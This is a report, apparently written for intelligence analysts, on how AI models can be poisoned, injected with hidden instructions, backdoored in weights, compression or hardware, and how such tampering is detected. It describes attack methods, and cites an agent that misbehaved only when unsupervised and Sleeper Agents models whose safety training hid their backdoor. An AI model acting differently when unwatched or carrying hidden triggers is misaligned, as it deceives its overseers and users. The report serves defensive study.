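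### Why open-source collection is exposed

Open-source intelligence is useful because it draws on so many sources, including local news, company records, social media and commercial imagery. Adversaries can publish in all of them, and they know agencies read them. Homeland Security News Wire notes that AI also makes forged documents and synthetic images cheap to produce in bulk.

Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes leaked plans from Russia's Social Design Agency, a company under US, British and EU sanctions. One plan called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with at least 100 articles edited every month to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. These were proposals from a contractor with an interest in sounding ambitious, but Bloomberg found three imitation encyclopedias that matched another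 plan, for Armenia. Their hosting company later blocked them.

### The Pravda network

The best-known case is the Pravda network, which is unconnected to the newspaper of that name. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year and that the model's developers exclude it from their training data. The network only republishes Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources (Meduza, 2025). The German broadcaster NDR traced 80% of the sources on the German site to Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

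Hardly anyone reads these sites, so the American Sunlight Project, a research group, proposed that their real audience is the crawlers that collect data for AI developers, and called the practice "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, members of the group describe manipulating chatbots only as the network's "potential intent", and nobody has published an order that proves it.

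In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested the chatbots of ten leading AI companies on false stories spread by the Pravda network. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the chatbots repeated the stories 34% of the time, debunked them 48% of the time and gave no answer 18% of the time. NDR counted citations instead and found Pravda sites cited as a source in only 2 of 30 queries.

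Critics of the grooming theory argue that chatbots seldom cite such sites, and do so mainly because of data voids, which are narrow topics that hardly anyone else has written about. A chatbot that searches for an obscure rumour may find only pages by the people spreading it.

If the network had changed models' weights, chatbots should repeat its claims even on subjects that reputable outlets cover well, whereas if data voids are responsible, they should do so mostly where other coverage is scarce. The newest evidence comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index on subjects chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. These rates are about twice NewsGuard's, which fits the data-void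 explanation, but the models and questions also differed. A proper test would ask the same models about both well-covered and poorly covered subjects.

The network's text has nevertheless reached training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from the network in Common Crawl, along with content from Russia's RT and a Chinese operation called Glassbridge. In some cases, a major open-weight model reproduced such material almost word for word when prompted. This shows that the model memorised some of the material, but not that the material changes its answers to ordinary questions.

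On balance, data voids explain more of what the audits found. This should still concern an intelligence agency, because its questions are often about subjects the press ignores, such as a minor shipping company, a provincial official or a garrison in a remote district. An adversary can also create stories about a subject before anyone else covers it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation into chatbots and Russian state media, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states target data voids for this reason. Finding the same claim on a dozen Pravda sites does not confirm it, because the repetition is circular reporting.

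### Prompt injection

Prompt injection hides text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material as one stream of text. Developers train the model to prioritise their instructions and the user's, but nothing in the stream physically separates an instruction from a document that the model is supposed to summarise.

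To attempt a prompt injection, an attacker only needs to write something that the model will later read. In intelligence work, the attacker could be someone under surveillance. If a model summarises a suspect's intercepted emails, the suspect can put text in front of it by sending an email. A successful injection might make the model leave a meeting out of its summary, and the analyst would see a short, accurate summary of everything else.

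ExecutiveGov describes demonstrations against commercial products. In one, a planted document caused ChatGPT to leak personal data from a connected Google Drive account. In another, researchers used the method to take over a smart home system. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, included in the launch figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about one strong attack in twenty succeeded on the first attempt, and about one in three succeeded when the attacker had ten attempts. Newer models have replaced it and may well have lower rates. But the difference between one attempt and ten matters for an agency that processes thousands of documents from the same adversary every week.

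### Deceiving cameras and other sensors

Armies have long used decoys and camouflage against human observers, and tricks that would not fool a person can fool a model. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes one test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent several days training a robot's detection system on Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. The Marines only had to realise that the model had learned what people look like when they walk, which required no technical knowledge or access to the model.

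An adversary can also attack during training. ExecutiveGov cites an example from West Point's Modern War Institute in which an adversary changes how its vehicles look in the images used to train a target-identification system. In either case, whoever receives the result sees an empty field, with no sign that the detector missed anything.

### What is new compared with older disinformation

Planting false documents for an opponent to find is an old practice, and Graf and colleagues model their attack on propaganda campaigns that use networks of automated accounts. Propaganda that nobody read used to be wasted effort, but now a crawler may collect it and a chatbot may repeat it in better prose to people who would never have visited the original site.

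One model can also spread the same falsehood to many readers. A single sceptical analyst may be enough to expose a forged letter, but if analysts in several agencies get a falsehood from the same model, they may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

When a model has learned a false claim from poisoned training data, the analyst also has no source to assess. Analysts can ask who wrote a forged letter and who benefits from it, but they can't ask this about the unknown web pages behind a model's claim. Poisoned retrieval is closer to traditional forgery because there is a document to assess.

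An attacker who poisons web text gives up some control. Banerjee and Aarne compare the method to "spray and pray", since the attacker can't know which pages will survive filtering or what a model will learn from them. A wartime deceiver could choose which general received the false plans, but usually had to work out from the enemy's movements whether the general had believed them. Someone who has poisoned a commercial model can check whether the poisoning worked by questioning the model, as long as the agency uses the same version as the public.

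## Tampering with a model's weights, files and hardware

An attacker who can reach a model itself can change its weights, replace the file that holds them or interfere with the computers that run it. These attacks don't depend on planted text getting through a developer's filters. Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data above all other routes, but their report concerns the most advanced models, which a few large companies build and guard. An agency that downloads a smaller model, adapts it and runs it on its own machines has more places to protect.

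### How a backdoor sits in the weights

A model with a backdoor gives normal answers until a trigger appears. If w stands for the weights of a clean model and w′ for those of the altered one, then:

f(x; w′) ≈ f(x; w) for ordinary inputs

f(x with trigger; w′) = the attacker's chosen output

The same weights produce the model's normal output and its triggered output, so an engineer has no separate piece of code to find and delete. If test questions don't contain the trigger, they check only the normal behavior, and the altered model scores about as well on them as the clean one.

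The fullest public study of the problem came from the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on TrojAI, a research program run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of ODNI. The paper defines a trojan as a backdoor that makes a neural network behave in a specific way when its input contains a specific trigger. For the program's tests, the team built 19,264 models, from tiny networks to language models with nine billion weights, and put trojans in about half of them.

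One of these models finds animals in photographs and draws a box around each. When one zebra in a herd has a small patch on it, the model marks every zebra except that one. The same design in a military detector could hide one vehicle in a convoy.

Finding the patch by luck might not expose the trojan either. Some of the program's triggers worked only on one kind of object, in one part of the image or in one colour. The researchers also trained models on correctly labelled pictures with the patch on other kinds of object, which taught the models to ignore it there. Other triggers, such as a sepia tint, covered the whole picture.

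In language models, the trigger was a word or short phrase. One trojaned model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product. It wrote new advertisements to suit the question, so it had learned a general behaviour rather than a fixed text. A model altered in the same way could give an analyst a correct summary followed by a slanted judgement.

Attackers can also design a backdoor to activate only in certain circumstances. Banerjee and Aarne describe one that requires two conditions together, such as signs that a file is American and the name of a particular company, so that it stays dormant during the developer's tests. Reese and colleagues cite an experimental agent that misbehaved only when it inferred that no human was supervising it.

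Reese and colleagues ran the program's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring, though the detectors could find only certain kinds of trojan.

### Who can alter a model on its way to an agency

TrojAI assumed that the buyer gets a finished model from somebody else and can't see how it was trained. Several organisations may handle the model before an analyst uses it.

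| Step | What happens | Who could alter the model |
|---|---|---|
| development | a company trains the weights | its staff, or an intruder in its network |
| repository | someone uploads the file for others to download | the uploader, an impostor, or anyone who breaks into the site |
| fine-tuning | a contractor or the agency trains the model further | whoever supplies the examples or runs the training |
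| compression | an engineer shrinks the weights to fit smaller machines | the engineer, or an earlier supplier who prepared for this step |
| deployment | servers or handheld devices load and run the model | administrators, hardware suppliers, or an intruder on the network |

Reese and colleagues give real cases for several of these steps. An intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code, although little is known about the incident. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers put a tampered model in a repository under a name that users could mistake for a trusted developer's. Other people have uploaded files that run malicious code on the computer that opens them, without needing a hidden trigger.

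An attacker who broke into a hosting service could reach many customers at once. The security company Wiz found weaknesses in Hugging Face, a popular model repository, that gave its researchers access to both public and private models. It found similar problems in an AI service run by the software company SAP. Wiz reported those problems so that SAP could fix them, but an intelligence service that found such a weakness first would have good reason to keep it secret. An agency that hosts its own models avoids sharing a service with other customers, but an intruder or a disloyal employee could still change the files.

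### Backdoors that appear only after compression

Compression deserves particular attention because engineers usually regard it as harmless. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes if each weight uses 16 bits, but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. That can decide whether it fits on a soldier's handheld device. The usual method, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values:

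ŵ = s × round(w / s)

Here w is the original weight, ŵ is the compressed one, and s is the size of the step between permitted values. If s is 0.1, weights of 0.27 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many full-size models therefore compress to the same compressed model, and they don't all behave alike. An attacker can look for a full-size model that behaves well but behaves badly once compressed.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, built models like this for military translation and political analysis, extending an attack that other researchers published in 2024. They took four models with between 1 billion and 1.3 billion weights and trained each one to misbehave. They then trained the full-size version to behave well again without changing the values its weights would round to.

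The translation models turned invented English military messages into Ukrainian. After compression, they often swapped friend and foe, so that hostile personnel at a checkpoint became friendly ones. The political models summarised news and policy texts, and a separate classifier scored the summaries from left to right on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated the shift as:

shift = average score after compression − average score at full size

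| Model | Measure | Full size | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | friend–foe terms swapped | 0% | 56% | 82% |
| M2M100 | friend–foe terms swapped | 0% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 | shift to the right | 0 (by definition) | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 | shift to the right | 0 (by definition) | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The translation result is stronger than the political one, because a swapped friend–foe term is plainly wrong. The political result shows only how much the two versions of a model differ. Its starting point is zero by definition, and the full-size models may not have been neutral, because the researchers used left-leaning texts to correct them. The classifier may also be biased.

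The attack depends on how the user compresses the model. A corrupt contractor may know which method an agency uses, but an outsider who uploads a model to a repository has to guess. To test a wrong guess, Dardini and colleagues prepared models for 8-bit compression, applied other methods and calculated how much of the effect remained:

transfer = effect under the method used ÷ effect under the method expected

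Under one 4-bit method, NLLB-200 swapped 46% of terms instead of 84%, keeping 55% of the backdoor's effect. It kept only 6% under two other 4-bit methods, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine whether the backdoor survives. M2M100 kept 6–7% under all three. A modified version of the attack raised NLLB-200's swaps under the first method from 46% to 72%, but made little difference to M2M100.

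Among the political models, Llama 3.2 kept none of its rightward bias under any of the 4-bit methods, and Gemma 3 kept at most 8%, after the researchers corrected their measure. The uncorrected ratios of 68–84% are misleading because they compare likelihood ratios in which 1 is neutral, so even an unbiased model would appear to retain most of the effect.

Dardini and colleagues did not test any live military system, and they do not assume that all armed forces skip tests after compression. Their military messages were synthetic, which may have made the swaps easier to learn. They ran each experiment once, and NLLB-200's swap rate under 8-bit compression was 56% in one experiment and 84% in another, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The attack also reduced the models' general quality, for instance by 5–6 points on a 100-point translation scale, and a strict buyer might notice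 this. How the attack would work on much larger models is unknown.

### The version tested and the version used

In all of these experiments, testing the compressed model would have exposed the behaviour. The danger arises when one team approves the full-size model and another compresses it later, because analysts and soldiers then use a different file from the one that was approved.

An agency that buys access to a commercial model may not know that it has this problem, because the supplier could switch to a compressed copy to save money and keep the same name and version number. Even a citation that records the model, version and prompt wouldn't show how the supplier had compressed the weights. Further fine-tuning raises the same problem, since it also produces weights that nobody has tested.

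Even the intended model file can behave differently on a chip that has been tampered with. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack on image classifiers developed by researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida. They altered at most three of a model's neurons, the small units that make up the network, to produce unusually high values when a trigger appeared. A circuit hidden in the chip detected those values and forced the model to give the output the attacker had chosen.

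In the simplest version of the attack, the model misclassified every triggered image in four datasets when it ran on the altered chip. Without that chip, it misclassified less than 1% of them, so someone testing it on an ordinary computer would approve it. The attacker needs access to both the model and the chip's design or manufacture. That would be hard for a lone intruder, but a state might manage it through a supplier, because outside firms design and make many specialised chips.

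### Changing the weights while a model runs

An attacker can also change the copy of the weights in the computer's memory without changing the stored file, so a hash of the file would still match the approved version. The attacker could presumably restore the original values afterwards, and investigators would then find a model that behaved normally.

The demonstration published in October 2026, which raised a model's estimate of the probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, was an attack of this kind. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the work as a partnership with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and emphasises that traditional security tools would not detect the compromise. In another test, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

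CNN reported that the probability of an invasion increased vastly, but didn't give the figures before and after. Rises from 2% to 20% and from 20% to 95% would both be vast, but they would lead to very different decisions.

The attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach either the server's data processing unit, which handles tasks such as networking, or its baseboard management controller, which lets administrators run the server remotely. Someone who controls the data processing unit can read and change the server's memory directly if certain security settings are off. Eclypsium told CNN that the attack takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing. On an isolated secret network, the attacker would probably need an insider, a contractor or equipment altered before delivery.

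Nvidia replied that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, partly agreed, saying that the attack is fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. Eclypsium sells protection for AI hardware and so gains from publicity about the danger, but both experts considered its findings credible.

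Nvidia therefore describes the method's novelty fairly, but its reply doesn't establish how many servers are exposed. Available protections may not be switched on. In a talk titled *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov, a researcher at the same security company, showed how to bypass the start-up checks on an Nvidia data processing unit and use it to attack the server's memory. In summer 2026, another researcher, HD Moore, disclosed several weaknesses in baseboard management controllers that attackers could use to get into such systems.

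Geller (2026) goes further in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, writing that compromising any one component of an AI system's hardware could let an adversary change the weights. The demonstration depended on particular components and settings, so it doesn't support such a broad claim.

Rowhammer attacks also change memory, but they use electrical interference. A program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip from 0 to 1 or back, even though the program has no permission to touch them. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, which does this in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor. Flipping one bit can matter because of how computers store weights. In a common 16-bit format, a normal number is:

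value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 15)

Flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. A change that large seems more likely to wreck a model than to steer it towards a chosen answer, so users would probably notice.

Later attacks give an intruder finer control. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports that two teams flipped bits in graphics memory to take over the whole computer, which would let an intruder rewrite weights at will. The attacks work only if a memory protection called the IOMMU is off, which Schneier says is the default in the computer's basic settings. An agency therefore can't assume that a new server arrives with it turned on.

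### Weaknesses that nobody planted

An adversary may not need to alter a model that already has a useful flaw. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop natural trojans by learning false shortcuts from their training data, for example by always associating cows with grass. An adversary who discovers the shortcut can use it like a planted trigger. The launcher detector that learned to recognise concrete pads has this kind of flaw.

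Natural trojans make it hard to tell an attack from a mistake. If a model misses every vehicle with a striped tarpaulin, somebody may have planted the trigger, or the training images may have contained striped tarpaulins only on market stalls. TrojAI's researchers had trouble with this even though they knew which models they had altered. Their detectors often raised false alarms over ordinary classification errors, and some clean models could be fooled by carefully designed patches that looked much like triggers. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger that looks like a shortcut the model learned by accident.

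An analyst sees the same output, with the vehicle missing, whether or not someone planted the flaw, but the agency's response depends on the cause. If someone planted it, the agency has to find out who had access and which other models they touched. If it is a natural trojan, which nobody planted, other models trained on similar images may have the same weakness. Anyone with a copy of the model can search for a natural trojan, so several adversaries may find it independently. Checking only for signs of unauthorised access would not reveal it.

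### Models shaped by their developer's state

Developers may also shape a model's answers to suit their government. Even when this isn't tampering, those answers are weak evidence because they don't depend on the facts.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, looked for such behaviour in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025), which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so any filters on the company's website could not have affected the results.

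DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. When testers used a common technique for getting past safety restrictions, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents based on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

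The last result may matter most to an intelligence agency, because anyone who can put text in front of an AI agent can try to divert it. Party narratives favour one government and concern subjects on which an analyst would expect bias. The 94% figure measures compliance with harmful requests, which has little to do with whether a model's reports are true.

CAISI's work can be criticized as political. Two months earlier, the White House had told it to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to warn that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. An even-handed study would also have measured how often American models repeat misleading claims by the US government. The headline four-to-one ratio also doesn't show the underlying rates, which could be 4% and 1% or 80% and 20%.

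The results also do not show that anyone planted a backdoor. A model may follow malicious instructions because its developer spent less on safety training. DeepSeek has since released newer models.

The results apply only to the copies that CAISI ran. Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it, compress it and upload the result under a similar name. An agency using such a copy would have to repeat the tests on it, whether the original developer was Chinese or American.

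## How tampering is detected and prevented

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor unless someone tries its trigger by chance. Researchers have therefore tried to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger, either by examining the model's weights or by searching for inputs that make it misbehave. IARPA's TrojAI program was the largest public effort of this kind. Its detectors worked well on many small models, but its final report describes detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, so agencies also need to keep people from tampering with models.

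### How TrojAI tested its detectors

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started work the following year. It wanted software that could estimate how likely a finished model was to contain a trojan. In 2022 IARPA expanded the program to cover more types of model and the removal of trojans as well as their detection.

The program ran as a series of contests called rounds. For each detection round, NIST and its partners trained a new collection of clean and trojaned models. They usually published some of the models for teams to practise on, kept others on NIST's servers as a hidden test, and held back another set. Teams packaged their detectors so NIST could run them unattended on machines with no internet access. If NIST had handed over the test models, researchers could have inspected them by hand, and a good score would not have shown that the software worked.

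Scores appeared on a public leaderboard, which outside teams could also enter. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could raise a detector's score through repeated adjustments without making it better in general. NIST used the held-back models to check for this. It also published fewer practice models as the program went on, from 1,000 image classifiers in June 2020 to 12 language models in April 2024.

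A detector estimates the probability that a model is trojaned. TrojAI first scored these estimates with cross-entropy, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Confident mistakes raise this score sharply, and lower scores are better. In August 2020, one team's detector scored 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Yet it was better than chance at ranking trojaned models above clean ones.

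Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and the program later switched to a measure called AUC:

AUC = P(a random trojaned model gets a higher score than a random clean one)

A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks models perfectly has an AUC of 1. Because AUC measures only the ranking, a detector with a high AUC can still give badly wrong probabilities for individual models.

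### Weight analysis

Weight analysis checks a model's weights for traces of a trojan. A team takes many models known to be clean or trojaned and summarises each one's weights as statistics, such as the largest value, the average and the spread in each layer. It then trains a simple classifier on these statistics to distinguish clean models from trojaned ones, and applies it to the suspect model. The check is fast and usually needs no input data.

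A team at the University of California San Diego used a trace that is easy to picture. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each label. If a trigger has to turn every kind of image into "speed limit", the row for that label tends to contain unusually large positive weights. The team added up each row and tested whether one total stood apart:

Q = (largest total − second largest) / (largest total − smallest)

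Suppose five labels have totals of 10, 11, 12, 12 and 21. Q is the gap between the two largest totals divided by the range, which is 9/11, or 0.82, so the label with 21 looks suspicious. If its total were 13, Q would be only 0.33. The method suits triggers that work on every kind of image, and could easily miss one that only makes the model misread stop signs as speed limit signs.

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two models that behave identically can have the same weights in different places. An attacker can also shuffle the neurons deliberately. To account for this, one team sorted the weights by size before comparing models. For small classifiers of handwritten digits, each trained from different random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. Sorting made the results worse when the models had started from the same weights and their weights already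 lined up. In one such case, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

Larger models were harder to check for trojans, probably because an attacker can spread a trojan over many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues are cautious about this trend because larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards to an input that would set off a trojan. For an image classifier, the software takes some clean pictures, picks a label that the trojan might produce, and lays a patch over each picture:

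x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

Here x is the original picture, p is the pattern on the patch, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. The software adjusts p and m in small steps to minimise

error(f(x′), chosen label) + λ × area of m

The first term falls as the model assigns the chosen label to more of the pictures. The second term keeps the patch small, and λ sets the balance between the two. The software then repeats the search for each of the other labels. A large enough patch can fool almost any classifier, so a label that needs only a tiny patch is a warning sign.

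Searching every label thoroughly takes a long time. A tool called K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% by focusing on the labels whose patches were shrinking fastest. Object detectors take even longer to scan because a trojan may affect any of the boxes the model draws. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while TrojAI's limit was 10 minutes. ODSCAN, another of the program's tools, finished in a few hundred seconds by narrowing the search to the most promising boxes.

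Words can't change in small steps the way pixels can. PICCOLO, a tool for language tasks, therefore represents each unknown word in the trigger as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary and gradually shifts the mixture towards the most likely words.

If the search succeeds, engineers have a trigger they can test, which is stronger evidence than suspicious weights. However, the small patch might also be a natural trojan. A tool called Ex-Ray reduces these false alarms by checking whether the patch only reproduces ordinary differences between two classes, and it improved one scanner's accuracy by 17–41%. The search also assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Researchers in the program devised GRASP, a way of planting a trojan that this kind of search fails to find.

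### Detection scores

The table gives the best AUC the teams reported for each method. A dash means the program's results include no score for that method in that round.

| Models | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| image classifiers | four rounds, 2020–21 | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
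| object detectors | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| sentiment classifiers | March and April 2021 | – | 0.94–0.95 |
| name recognition in text | May 2021 | – | 0.92 |
| question answering | September 2021 | – | 0.92 |
| three language tasks together | January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| question answering | August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| agents in a simple game | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| agents in a varied game | August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
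| PDF malware detectors | December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| large language models | April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The program lists its game scores under trigger inversion, but the method behind them measures how strongly each part of the scene affects the agent's decisions instead of reconstructing a trigger. A trojaned agent may, for example, show no aversion to lava.

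About half of TrojAI's models had trojans, which makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If one downloaded model in 1,000 has a trojan, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

A negative result can be more useful than a positive one. If an agency thought a model had a 5% chance of containing a trojan, a negative result from the same detector would reduce that to about 0.6%. That figure holds only if the detector would catch the adversary's trojan as often as it catches the ones in TrojAI's models. NIST published many of those models and several teams published their code, so a foreign intelligence service could keep changing its trojan until the known detectors missed it.

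### Weak transfer between rounds and domains

To test whether detectors had become too specialised, NIST ran entries from three rounds of image classifiers on models from the other rounds. One team's detector did well on its own round, December 2020, but poorly on the rounds before and after it. Another did well on the February 2021 round but not on the two earlier ones. Only some teams, notably one led by Perspecta with Purdue and Rutgers, produced detectors that worked more widely as the rounds went on. All the models classified images, so a switch between images and text can't explain the failures.

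A similar cause probably explains why the weight-analysis score for object detectors fell from 0.96 to 0.75. The August 2022 round used one dataset and two model designs, while the later round used several datasets and more designs. Moving from images to language took the teams substantial extra work, even when the general idea stayed the same. One exception was the method for game-playing agents, which scored 0.98 on the varied game without any adjustment.

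An agency that buys a detector should ask for its results on models of the same kind that were built by people who did not train the detector.

### Large language models

The score for language models was perfect because the trojans were easy to find, so it need not contradict the program's verdict that these models are a "security crisis" and existing detection methods are obsolete. The hidden test had only 12 models, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If half of them had trojans, a random ranking would be perfect only once in 924 tries.

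Each trojan linked a fixed trigger to a fixed reply, and the models had memorised both. One model, given the word "mercury", would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The leading detector, BAIT, searches for the reply rather than the trigger. It tries each word fragment in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks how the model continues. Most openings have many plausible continuations, but a trojaned model given the start of its memorised reply completes it with near certainty. In a wider test on 125 language models, including three that OpenAI hosts, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98.

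The evaluators then made detection harder by using trojans that change what a reply is about but let the model choose the words, like the one that inserts an advertisement into a correct answer. These trojans have no fixed sentence for BAIT to find. Other researchers edited a model's weights directly so that a whole topic, such as computer science, acted as the trigger.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word phrases, and testing them all at 1,000 per second would take more than 850 years.

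### Removing a trojan

An agency that finds a trojan in an expensive model may still want to keep the model. Engineers can remove the neurons that respond to the trigger, retrain the model on clean examples or filter suspicious inputs. A method called SEAM trains the model on randomly labelled examples until it forgets both its intended task and the trojan, then retrains it on the intended task.

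TrojAI scored removal with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = ((A₀ − A₁) / A₀) × (C₁ / C₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after treatment, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on normal inputs. Halving the success rate with no loss of accuracy gives 0.5.

On image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. The best method compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, then corrects it. Reese and colleagues give its score as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another.

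Treatment worked much less well on language models. The best entry on the leaderboard at the end of 2024 scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time after treatment. Even that score overstates the treatment's success, because the test counted each clean model as a complete trojan removal. Another entry reduced the rate at which triggers worked to 41%, but its models then scored 25% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, the score expected from guessing.

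Training meant to remove a backdoor can also make it harder to detect. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, which the TrojAI team reviews, such training sometimes taught the model to recognise the backdoor's trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from testers. The team concludes that defenders can't be certain a treated model is free of backdoors.

### Recovering the rule behind a trigger

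A backdoor's trigger may be a rule that countless inputs satisfy, such as being written in a certain style. Blocking individual inputs won't stop an attacker who can write new ones, so the defender needs to find the rule itself. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that the defender can often do this. The proof covers backdoors in which the rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. To recover the rule in these cases, a defender with access to the weights needs no more labelled examples than the attacker used.

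The attacker relied on a training procedure to teach the model, from examples, the rule for when the backdoor activates, so the defender can run the same procedure on a similar set of examples. If the backdoor responds wrongly to at most 5% of inputs with the trigger and at most 5% of those without it, the defender's version of the rule will be wrong at most 5% of the time. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model to learn, so the attack fails.

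Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion weights. Planting and recovery both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, but neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This proof doesn't change TrojAI's conclusion about language models. It concerns recovering the rule for what triggers a backdoor once somebody knows the backdoor exists. The defender needs examples already labelled as triggering it or not, and an agency that suspects nothing has none. Recovering the rule would be most useful after an incident, when investigators could apply it to old files and find which other answers the backdoor had affected.

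### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A supplier that controls the whole training process can hide a backdoor much better than someone who only poisons data. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) with two constructions.

The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The supplier turns an honest model f into an altered model g:

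g(x) = the attacker's chosen output, if x contains a valid signature

g(x) = f(x), otherwise

In a picture, the signature could hide in changes of brightness too small to notice. To find an input on which g and f differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which no feasible amount of testing can do if the signature scheme is secure. The result applies to any model, but only to testers who can just submit inputs and see outputs. An engineer who inspects the network itself might notice the part that checks signatures.

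The second construction stays hidden even under a full inspection of the weights and training data, but the proof covers only a narrower class called random-feature models, which have a layer of random weights that training never changes. The supplier uses the agreed data and algorithm but secretly chooses the weights that are supposed to be random. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems on lattices, which cryptographers also use to protect messages, are too hard to solve in practice.

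Large language models aren't random-feature models, so the second result does not show that an inspector with full access to their weights would fail to find a backdoor. Ordinary backdoors can still be detected despite both results, as TrojAI's scores demonstrate. Kaneko excludes both constructions from the newer proof because they don't rely on poisoned labels.

The theorem also does not rule out prevention. An agency that supplied the random numbers itself and repeated the training would block the second construction. The agency may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it first. According to Reese and colleagues, research by Goldwasser and others provides evidence that removal could be practical and might avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection. For example, slightly blurring every picture should spoil a signature that depends on exact pixel values, although an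 attacker might design one that survives blurring.

### What each preventive check proves

Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining four defences: securing the computers that train and run models, auditing the data, auditing the model and monitoring it in use. They consider all four underdeveloped. People tend to draw broader conclusions from each of the usual checks than it supports.

| Check | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
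|---|---|---|
| signed and hashed model file | the file is unchanged since the keyholder signed it | it already had a backdoor, or somebody stole the key |
| provenance record | who reportedly handled the model and data, and when | entries are false or missing |
| data audit | reviewers found no poison in what they examined | they missed it or didn't recognise it |
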